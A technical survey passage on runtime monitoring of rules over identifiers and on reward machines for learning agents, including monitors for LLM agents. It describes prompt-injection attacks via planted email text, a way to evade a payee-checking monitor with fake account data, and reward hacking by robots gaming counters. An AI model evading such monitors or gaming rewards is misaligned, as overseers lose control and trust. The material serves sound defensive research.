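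### Verdicts before the end

A breach of Rule B, C or D is final as soon as it appears in the run. No finite part of an infinite run can confirm or refute Rule A. If the run is finite, the monitor can give a provisional verdict, as in the last column of the first table, but the next event may reverse it.

Some breaches become inevitable before they appear in the run. Under the site rule that each shift consists of rounds of "find, find, deliver", no finished shift can meet both Rule A and Rule B. Failure is therefore certain before the first event, but a monitor with a pending set reports it only at the end of the shift.

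A monitor that raises every alarm as early as possible would have to decide after each event whether any continuation can still meet the rules. Before the first event, this is the satisfiability problem. This problem is therefore undecidable in general for some rules, even though checking whether a finished run met them is easy.

Practical monitors detect some breaches late. ContrAgent, the monitor for language-model agents in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, keeps a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy and rewrites it after every event. It raises an alarm when the formula simplifies to "false". The alarm is always correct, but it can come later than the event that made the breach inevitable.

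### Adding a deadline

A deadline lets the monitor detect a breach of Rule A during the run. Suppose the robot must deliver each package within three events of finding it. The six-event run breaks this rule at event 4, because the robot found p1 at event 1 and does not deliver it until event 5. With a limit of four events, the run passes.

The monitor now also stores when the robot found each pending package. If every package has the same time limit, the monitor needs to check only the one that has waited longest.

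A monitor needs a clock to check deadlines set in minutes. If the robot gets stuck and logs nothing, a monitor that acts only on events will not detect that the deadline has passed, so the log should include regular time signals. MonPoly, a widely used monitoring tool, has this limitation. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives the example of a condition that must hold throughout the next three time units. If the condition is false immediately, the breach is already certain, but MonPoly reports it only at the first event more than three units later.

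### Monitors with registers

*Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) presents TOPL, a tool that monitors Java programs. TOPL's identifiers are references to objects, which a program can create without limit. The user describes a violation, and the tool translates this into a nondeterministic automaton with the same expressive power as a register automaton. It then modifies the Java program so that the relevant method calls produce events.

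The monitor tracks every configuration (a state plus the register contents) that the automaton could be in. For violations of Rule A, it would have a single configuration in "watch", plus one in "wait" for each pending package, so it would effectively store the set of pending packages. The log would also need an "end of shift" event to move any configuration still in "wait" to the error state.

More configurations make the monitor slower, so users can set a maximum. The monitor may then miss violations, but every violation it reports is real. Grigore and colleagues measured the effect using DaCapo, a set of open-source Java programs. One rule they checked forbade a program to continue stepping through a collection after changing it, and another forbade writing to a closed file.

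| Program | Without monitoring | Collection rule, at most 3 configurations | Collection rule, at most 10 | File rule, at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eclipse | 17.4 s | 30.9 s | 41.7 s | 22.8 s |
| pmd | 3.1 s | 93.5 s | 240.3 s | 3.3 s |
| xalan | 1.5 s | 425.0 s | 360.9 s | 1.2 s |

The collection rule made xalan more than 200 times slower, while the file rule had little effect on pmd or xalan, probably because these programs step through collections far more often than they use files. The extra memory was negligible. The tool was not optimised, so the times are more useful for comparing rules than for estimating the overhead of a current monitor.

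### One small automaton per package

Parametric trace slicing monitors a run without using registers. The monitor splits the record into one slice for each package, removes the identifiers and runs an ordinary finite automaton on each slice. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) presents a general version that works with any monitor for events without identifiers.

The six-event example has three slices, each "find, deliver". After the fifth event, the slice for p3 is only "find", so the run does not yet meet Rule A. The monitor needs no list of packages in advance because it builds the slices from identifiers that occur in the run, as *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) explains.

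A small example in *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019) has the same structure as this run:

find p1, deliver p2, deliver p1, find p2

The slice for p1 is "find, deliver", which meets Rule C. The slice for p2 is "deliver, find", which breaks it, so the monitor rejects the whole run.

The monitor must separate the slices before it removes the identifiers. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) describes PyMOP, a monitoring system for Python that applies slicing to rules about files. In one example, the program checks its access to one file and opens another. A monitor that ignored which file each event refers to would wrongly report a violation.

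For Rule D, each "depot empty" report goes into every slice. Rule E needs a slice for every pair of packages. Under Rule A, the automaton for a package returns to its starting state on delivery, so the monitor can delete that automaton. The remaining automata again correspond to the pending set.

Grigore and colleagues point out that slicing cannot follow an arbitrarily long chain of identifiers, because it analyses each slice separately. This would matter if workers repeatedly repacked a parcel and gave it a new label each time. A register automaton can follow the parcel by overwriting the old label with the new one.

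### First-order temporal monitors

MonPoly and DejaVu accept formulas with quantifiers over identifiers. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes how MonPoly treats each event as a small database that formulas can query. If "once" means "now or earlier", Rule C is

∀p (deliver(p) → once find(p))

Rule D uses "since", the past version of "until":

report → ¬∃p (¬deliver(p) since find(p))

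The bracketed part means the robot has found p and has not delivered it since. Replacing "report" with "end of shift" turns this into a formula for Rule A on finished runs. This formula is useful because DejaVu accepts only past operators, and MonPoly requires a time limit on every future operator except an outermost "always".

DejaVu represents sets of identifiers as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests on bits. In the six-event example, p1, p2 and p3 could have the codes 00, 01 and 10. The pending set after event 4 is p1 and p3, which a diagram can describe with one test, "the last bit is 0". Diagrams are often much smaller than lists, but the lower bound on memory still applies, so some sets need large diagrams. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) presents a library that uses the same technique and also handles deadlines and numerical signals.

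Identifiers make monitoring considerably slower. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) tested a prototype for a timed logic with the freeze operator. Its running time grew faster than the event rate, because the monitor must store more distinct values when logs are busier. For rules without identifiers, running time grew linearly, and the prototype processed logs significantly faster even at ten times the event rate. MonPoly was up to 1,000 times faster than the 2017 prototype on comparable rules.

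However, MonPoly requires events in order. If two scanners send their events over a slow network, "deliver p1" may arrive before "find p1" and look like a breach of Rule C. *POLIMON* (2024) describes a monitor that accepts late events. On a ten-minute stream with an event rate of 200, the limit on the size of its stored state rose when more events arrived out of order, because gaps in the record stayed open longer.

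*A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) reports that MonPoly's memory use peaked at 20, 31 and 165 megabytes on one rule. The paper's own system outperformed MonPoly when it deleted history it no longer needed.

### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as "open file" or "send money". Each call has a name and arguments, so a log of calls is already a data word, often with several identifiers per event. A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can block calls as well as observe them.

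Blocking works for a rule such as "pay only people whose details you have looked up", which has the form of Rule C. It is not enough for a rule like Rule A, because no single call breaks that rule. For such a rule, the monitor can only remind the agent of what is pending or flag the problem when the agent tries to stop.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rule language can require an agent to close every file it opens. This is Rule A with different labels, and the file names need not be known in advance. Before each call, a solver checks whether the run can still continue in a way that meets the rules. If the agent tries to stop with a file open, Agent-C records that the run ended in error. Its guarantee therefore covers only runs that end normally, and it does not force the agent to close the file.

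Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. On the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, followed the rules in 93% of runs without Agent-C and in all of them with it. Full compliance was expected because Agent-C rejects calls that break the rules, but the share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 76.5% to 80.5%. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per task across the shop and airline tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

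*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also allows rules about every value that occurs in a run. Its monitor blocks calls that definitely break a rule and checks "eventually" rules only after the run ends. In tests with seven models, compliance improved for five when the monitor blocked a call with a warning but let the agent insist. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models, because the agent had no chance to recover.

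ContrAgent's rules use a fixed list of conditions, so they cannot refer to every file an agent might open. At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any action that is still due. On a benchmark of customer-service procedures, agents without the rules completed 91% of permitted tasks and correctly refused 32% of forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, they completed 90% and refused 98%. With a second language model acting as a judge, they also refused 98% of forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of permitted ones. On recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

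*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied MonPoly to recorded runs, including attacks in which text planted in an email or document is meant to misdirect the agent. Its general rules required approval before any risky action. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action there. They flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

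A rule about identifiers separated the two better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

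An attacker could defeat this rule by planting a line in the record that looked like account data. One such line made the payee seem familiar in 94% of the banking runs that the monitor had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. This stopped the planted lines without changing the detection or false-alarm rates, but an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade the monitor.

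## Rewards for learning agents when the number of objects is unknown

A monitor can check whether a robot has followed Rule A, but a robot that learns by trial and error also needs a reward, a number it receives after each action. The robot learns to make its total reward as large as possible. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the current state of the environment, the action and the next state. Rule A does not fit this model because delivering p1 completes the job only if nothing else is pending, and the robot's surroundings may look the same either way.

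### Reward machines

A reward machine supplies the missing memory. In the definition by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, it has a finite list of propositions, finitely many states, and rules that give the next state and the reward for each input. A labelling function takes one step of the environment (state, action, next state) and returns the propositions that are true at that step. For a single known package, two transitions are enough:

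| State | Input | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing pending | find₁ | pending | 0 |
| pending | deliver₁ | nothing pending | 1 |

Any other input leaves the state unchanged and pays nothing.

The agent learns on a combined state space, in which each state is a pair of an environment state and a machine state. The reward depends only on the current pair and the next step, so ordinary learning methods apply. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each combination of pair and action. In a warehouse with 100 grid cells, the combined space has 200 states with the machine above. With 20 listed packages, the machine needs 2²⁰ states, and the combined space has about 105 million.

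Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, measured the effect of this growth. In 10 × 10 grids with two to eight boxes to collect in any order, ordinary reward machines ran out of memory above five boxes. Their alternative gives each machine state an agenda, the set of subtasks that remain. The agent learns one policy for reaching each box, so the number of policies grows linearly with the number of boxes. It also learns a rule for choosing the next box, which still uses a table with an entry for every machine state. The method found optimal routes with two boxes and with eight.

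An agenda is the closest thing these machines have to a set of pending packages. But an agenda starts full, contains only subtasks from a known list, and can only shrink, whereas the pending set for Rule A starts empty and grows whenever the robot finds a package.

As of late 2026, reward machines are still defined over a finite list of propositions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) allows the labelling function to make mistakes but keeps the list finite. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) also uses a finite list. It has a language model write the machine from a plain instruction and a second model detect the propositions in images. The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts. In one task, an agent in a simulated 3D room had to pick up all six objects, taking red ones before blue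 and blue before green. With an expert-written machine it succeeded in 74% of episodes, compared with at most 25% for methods without a reward machine. The six objects are again a fixed list, and Parac, Ardon and colleagues say that reward machines cannot count.

### "All" in first-order reward machines

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels the transitions of a reward machine with first-order formulas, which can contain "for all" and "there exists". The test environment is a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints, and one task is to visit all yellow checkpoints and then go to a goal cell. The machine uses a single state for visiting the yellow checkpoints, however many there are.

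The agent sees only the checkpoint in its own cell, so no single observation can show that it has visited them all. The machine therefore keeps a buffer of observations:

1. It adds the latest observation to the buffer.
2. It tests the formulas on the transitions out of its current state. A "for all" formula holds if the buffer contains every instance of it, while a "there exists" formula needs an instance in the latest observation.
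3. If a formula holds, the machine changes state and empties the buffer.

"For all" ranges over a list of constants, which names 13 objects in the example. If the list contains yellow checkpoints 0, 1 and 2, and the agent finds and visits only 0 and 1, the formula is false even though the agent visited every yellow checkpoint it found. If the list contains only 0 and 1, and the agent visits both but finds a third without visiting it, the formula is true. When the program learns the machine from experience, it compiles the list from recorded runs, so nobody has to write it, but "all" still refers to the objects on the list rather than those found in the current run.

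Adding separate predicates for finding and delivering doesn't solve the problem. If no package appears twice, Rule A at the end of a shift would be ∀X (find(X) → deliver(X)), but each quantifier in this language applies to a single predicate. The nearest formula is (∀X find(X)) → (∀X deliver(X)), which is true for a robot that overlooks one listed package and delivers nothing.

To learn a policy, the agent also needs a record of which checkpoints it has visited, so Ardon and colleagues add one yes-or-no indicator per listed checkpoint to its state. The machine stays small, but the combined state space is still 4 times as large with two checkpoints, 16 times with four and 64 times with six.

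They compared the method with one that learns ordinary reward machines:

| Task | First-order machine | Ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | correct after 3 rounds of machine learning | correct after 4 rounds, with slower policy learning |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | solved | solved about equally well |
| Any blue checkpoint, both yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | solved, as well as with a hand-written machine | timed out |

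On the first task, a standard learning algorithm without memory failed, and a version with a recurrent network did well but did not find the optimal route. The team then reused the machine and policies from that task in grids with four and six yellow checkpoints, retraining only the policy for the yellow checkpoints. The agent learned much faster this way than from scratch. The formula therefore also applies to a new grid, where it refers to that grid's checkpoints.

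### Counting packages

If packages are interchangeable, a counter can replace the list. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. Each transition can depend on which counters are zero, and can add a fixed amount to each counter or subtract one from it. For Rule A, the machine would add one for each package found, subtract one for each package delivered, and give a reward when the counter returned to 0.

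In one experiment, an agent had to visit the letter A some number of times, then B and C, and then D as often as it had visited A. A single counting automaton worked for any number of visits, while the methods based on reward machines needed a separate machine for each number. Over 40 trials, the agent with the counting automaton needed far fewer steps of experience. In another experiment, an agent collected a random amount of mail, made one coffee per recipient and delivered everything. The counting automaton used two counters and three non-terminal states for any amount of mail, whereas a reward machine needs a state for every combination of stage and count. The agent with counters also learned faster than both reward-machine methods in every case.

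Only numbers matter in these tasks. With named packages, the counter can be wrong in either direction:

| Run | Counter | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| find p1, find p1, deliver p1 | 1 | none |
| find p1, find p2, deliver p1, deliver p1 | 0 | p2 |

In the first run, the robot satisfies Rule A but gets no reward. The second error is worse for training because the robot gets a reward for a run that breaks the rule. If p2 is hard to reach and p1 is easy to pick up again, a learning agent can discover that delivering p1 twice earns the reward sooner.

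A program that recognises p1 could filter out repeats before they reach the counter. The labelling function cannot do this alone, because it receives only one step at a time and has no record of earlier names. Filtering works if the environment keeps that record, as in the grids of Levina and colleagues, where a collected box disappears. Otherwise the filter must store the names itself, which requires the memory the counter was meant to replace.

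Two counters can carry out any computation, so they could store the pending set as a coded number if the log spelled out package names in digits. But the agent would have to learn on a combined space that includes the counter values. Bester and colleagues bound each counter by the episode length times the largest increment. For 200 steps and increments of 1, two counters have about 40,000 combinations for each machine state. Coding every possible set of n packages takes at least 2ⁿ combinations of machine state and counter values, so the growth is as bad as with a list.

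### Stacks of parcels

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to reward machines, a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the top symbol. They mention collecting and delivering any number of parcels as a use. In their parcel experiment, an event at the start determines a sequence of location types, such as a shopping mall and then a clothing store, and the agent must deliver to a location of each type in order. The stack stores these types, not the names of parcels the agent has found.

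The machine's stack could not hold the names, because its symbols come from a finite list. In another task, an agent first touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and the machine stores only whether each number is odd or even. The agent must then work through the stored symbols from the top, touching one of two other balls for each.

The order of deliveries causes a second difficulty, even if there are only two kinds of package and their names don't matter. Suppose the robot finds n small packages and then m large ones, and delivers all the small ones first. To match the small deliveries, a machine with a single stack would have to remove the symbols for the large packages on top, and it would then lose the count of large packages. No such machine can check this pattern for all n and m, but a machine with two counters can.

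A stack also enlarges the combined state space. In one task, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route, so the stack records its moves in four directions. There are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks of up to 20 moves. Varricchione and colleagues prove that, for a similar task, counters also need a number of configurations exponential in the episode length. They therefore let the policy see only the top k symbols of the stack. In the maze, there are five cases with k = 1 (four directions and an empty stack) and 21 with k = 2.

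| Task | Policy sees the top symbol | Policy sees the whole stack | Counting automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one letter as often as another | solved | not solved during training | solved by one of two algorithms |
| Retrace a route, 5 × 5 maze | solved | solved | solved by one of two algorithms |
| Retrace a route, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes | solved | not solved | not solved |
| Eight deliveries on a 20 × 20 grid | solved | not solved consistently | not tested |

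The agent with the whole stack could eventually learn a policy at least as good, but its table is so large that it needs much more training.

Agents trained on four deliveries could also learn to complete eight, but only a hierarchical method did this reliably. In this method, one policy chooses the next subtask and others carry it out. The policies that carry out subtasks receive only the top symbol, so a longer list doesn't give them unfamiliar inputs.

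An agent that cannot see the rest of the stack may also be unable to follow the best policy. In another test, an agent had to order the right amount of soap for one to five paint stains, each represented by a symbol on the stack. Only the agent that could see all five symbols learned to order the right amount every time. Likewise, a delivery robot that sees only one pending package at a time cannot plan a short route for delivering several packages.

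### A reward machine that stores names

Other extensions add different kinds of memory or tests. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks, which can enforce deadlines, but each pending package would need its own clock. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (2022) uses symbolic automata, whose transitions can test values from an infinite range but cannot store a value to compare with a later event. A 2019 system by Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani has registers, but according to Varricchione and colleagues, these registers hold numbers that measure how well the agent has completed its subtasks.

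As of early December 2026, no published reward machine appears to store identifiers from an unlimited supply. Building one is easy, since the monitor for Rule A already keeps the pending set and could give a reward when that set changes, but learning a policy with it is hard.

A table with an entry for the pending set {p1, p2} contains nothing about {p7, p9}, which the robot may face later. The learner must therefore treat two situations as the same if renaming the packages turns one into the other. The renaming must apply to the whole combined state, including where each package is. For example, five pending packages can occupy five different cells of a 100-cell grid in 9,034,502,400 ways if their names matter, but in only 75,287,520 ways if they do not. Using this symmetry reduces the number of states by a factor of 120 and removes the need to list names, but it still leaves far too many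 states for a simple table.

The policy also needs to accept an unordered set of any size as input. One way is to apply the same function to the description of each pending package (its position, weight and so on) and add the results, since a sum does not depend on order. To choose its next target, the robot can score every pending package with a shared function and pick the one with the highest score. It also needs one policy for fetching a package from any given place, instead of a separate policy for each named box.

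Finally, something has to limit the growth of the pending set. *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024) points out that infinite alphabets require infinite state spaces, and that automata with unrestricted infinite state spaces can recognise every language. Up to renaming, k registers have only finitely many kinds of contents, but a pending set that can grow without limit has infinitely many, one for each size.

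A designer can limit the robot's list to k packages, but how the robot handles a full list then becomes part of the goal. If packages found while the list is full do not count, the robot can ignore them. If exceeding the limit ends the episode with a penalty, the robot may learn to avoid full shelves.

Even if the robot has a perfect memory, the reward can discourage it from searching. Suppose it receives 1 at the end of a shift if nothing is pending. A robot that stays on its charger receives this reward every time, because it meets Rule A vacuously. A reward of 1 for each package delivered encourages searching, but there is then no penalty for abandoning a package.

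A compromise is to give a reward of 1 for each pending package delivered and subtract c for each one still pending at the end. If the robot delivers a found package with probability q, finding it brings an expected reward of q − c(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than c/(1 + c). The chance of delivery must therefore be above 50% for c = 1 and above 90% for c = 9. A large penalty brings the robot closer to Rule A on the packages it finds, but reduces its incentive to find any. The goal is now soft, like the hallway robot's open world quantified goals. The robot also earns the reward again each time it finds and delivers the same package, so the designer must either enforce Rule B or give the reward only once per name.

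### Learning the rule from runs

A designer who cannot write the rule down may still be able to judge individual shifts as good or bad. Systems by Ardon and colleagues and by Parac, Nodari and colleagues learn reward machines from recorded runs, but only over finite lists of propositions. For data words, some programs learn register automata.

*Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest algorithm in RALib, a library for learning register automata. The learner uses membership queries to ask whether the rule allows a particular data word, and equivalence queries to ask whether a proposed automaton is correct. The answer to an equivalence query is either "yes" or a data word on which the automaton is wrong. If the verdict on a continuation depends on whether a new identifier equals an earlier one, the automaton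 must store the earlier one in a register.

Finding these dependencies takes many tests. After three events with different identifiers, the next two events can repeat earlier identifiers or introduce new ones in 17 ways, and an earlier algorithm tried them all. The new algorithm uses what it has already learned about the registers, and in most cases needs only one test to tell two states apart. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of events, since five deliveries after five different finds allow 10,427 combinations. On benchmarks that included five server implementations of DTLS, a network security protocol, the new algorithm needed significantly fewer tests than its two predecessors.

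The algorithm produces deterministic automata, but no deterministic automaton can express Rule A. Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues guarantee success only if the rule sorts all data words into finitely many classes, where two words in the same class have the same continuations up to renaming. Under Rule A, after n different finds, the robot's duties involve n identifiers, so each n gives a new class. The learner would propose an automaton that handles up to k pending packages, receive a counterexample with more, add registers, and repeat this cycle forever.

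With a limit of five pending packages, the learner can finish. The automaton needs seven states, one for each number of pending packages from 0 to 5 and one for runs that exceed the limit. The earlier construction needed 33 because it recorded which registers were full. RALib's automata can move identifiers between registers and so keep the full ones together.

Nominal L*, a related algorithm for nominal automata, is also designed for deterministic ones. *Residuality and Learning for Nondeterministic Nominal Automata* identifies a class of nondeterministic automata, called residual automata, that a learner can construct from finitely many observations. Each state of a residual automaton accepts exactly the continuations that turn some opening sequence of events into an accepted one.

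This class also excludes Rule A, but it does include the set of runs that violate the rule. The state "watch" accepts every continuation that breaks the rule from the start. After "find p1", a run breaks the rule if the robot never delivers p1 or if it leaves some other package behind. To accept both kinds of run, the state "wait" needs two changes from the earlier automaton. On another find, it may store the new package in place of p1, and on the delivery of p1, it returns to "watch". One register is still enough, so a learner for residual automata could find Rule A by learning which runs violate it.
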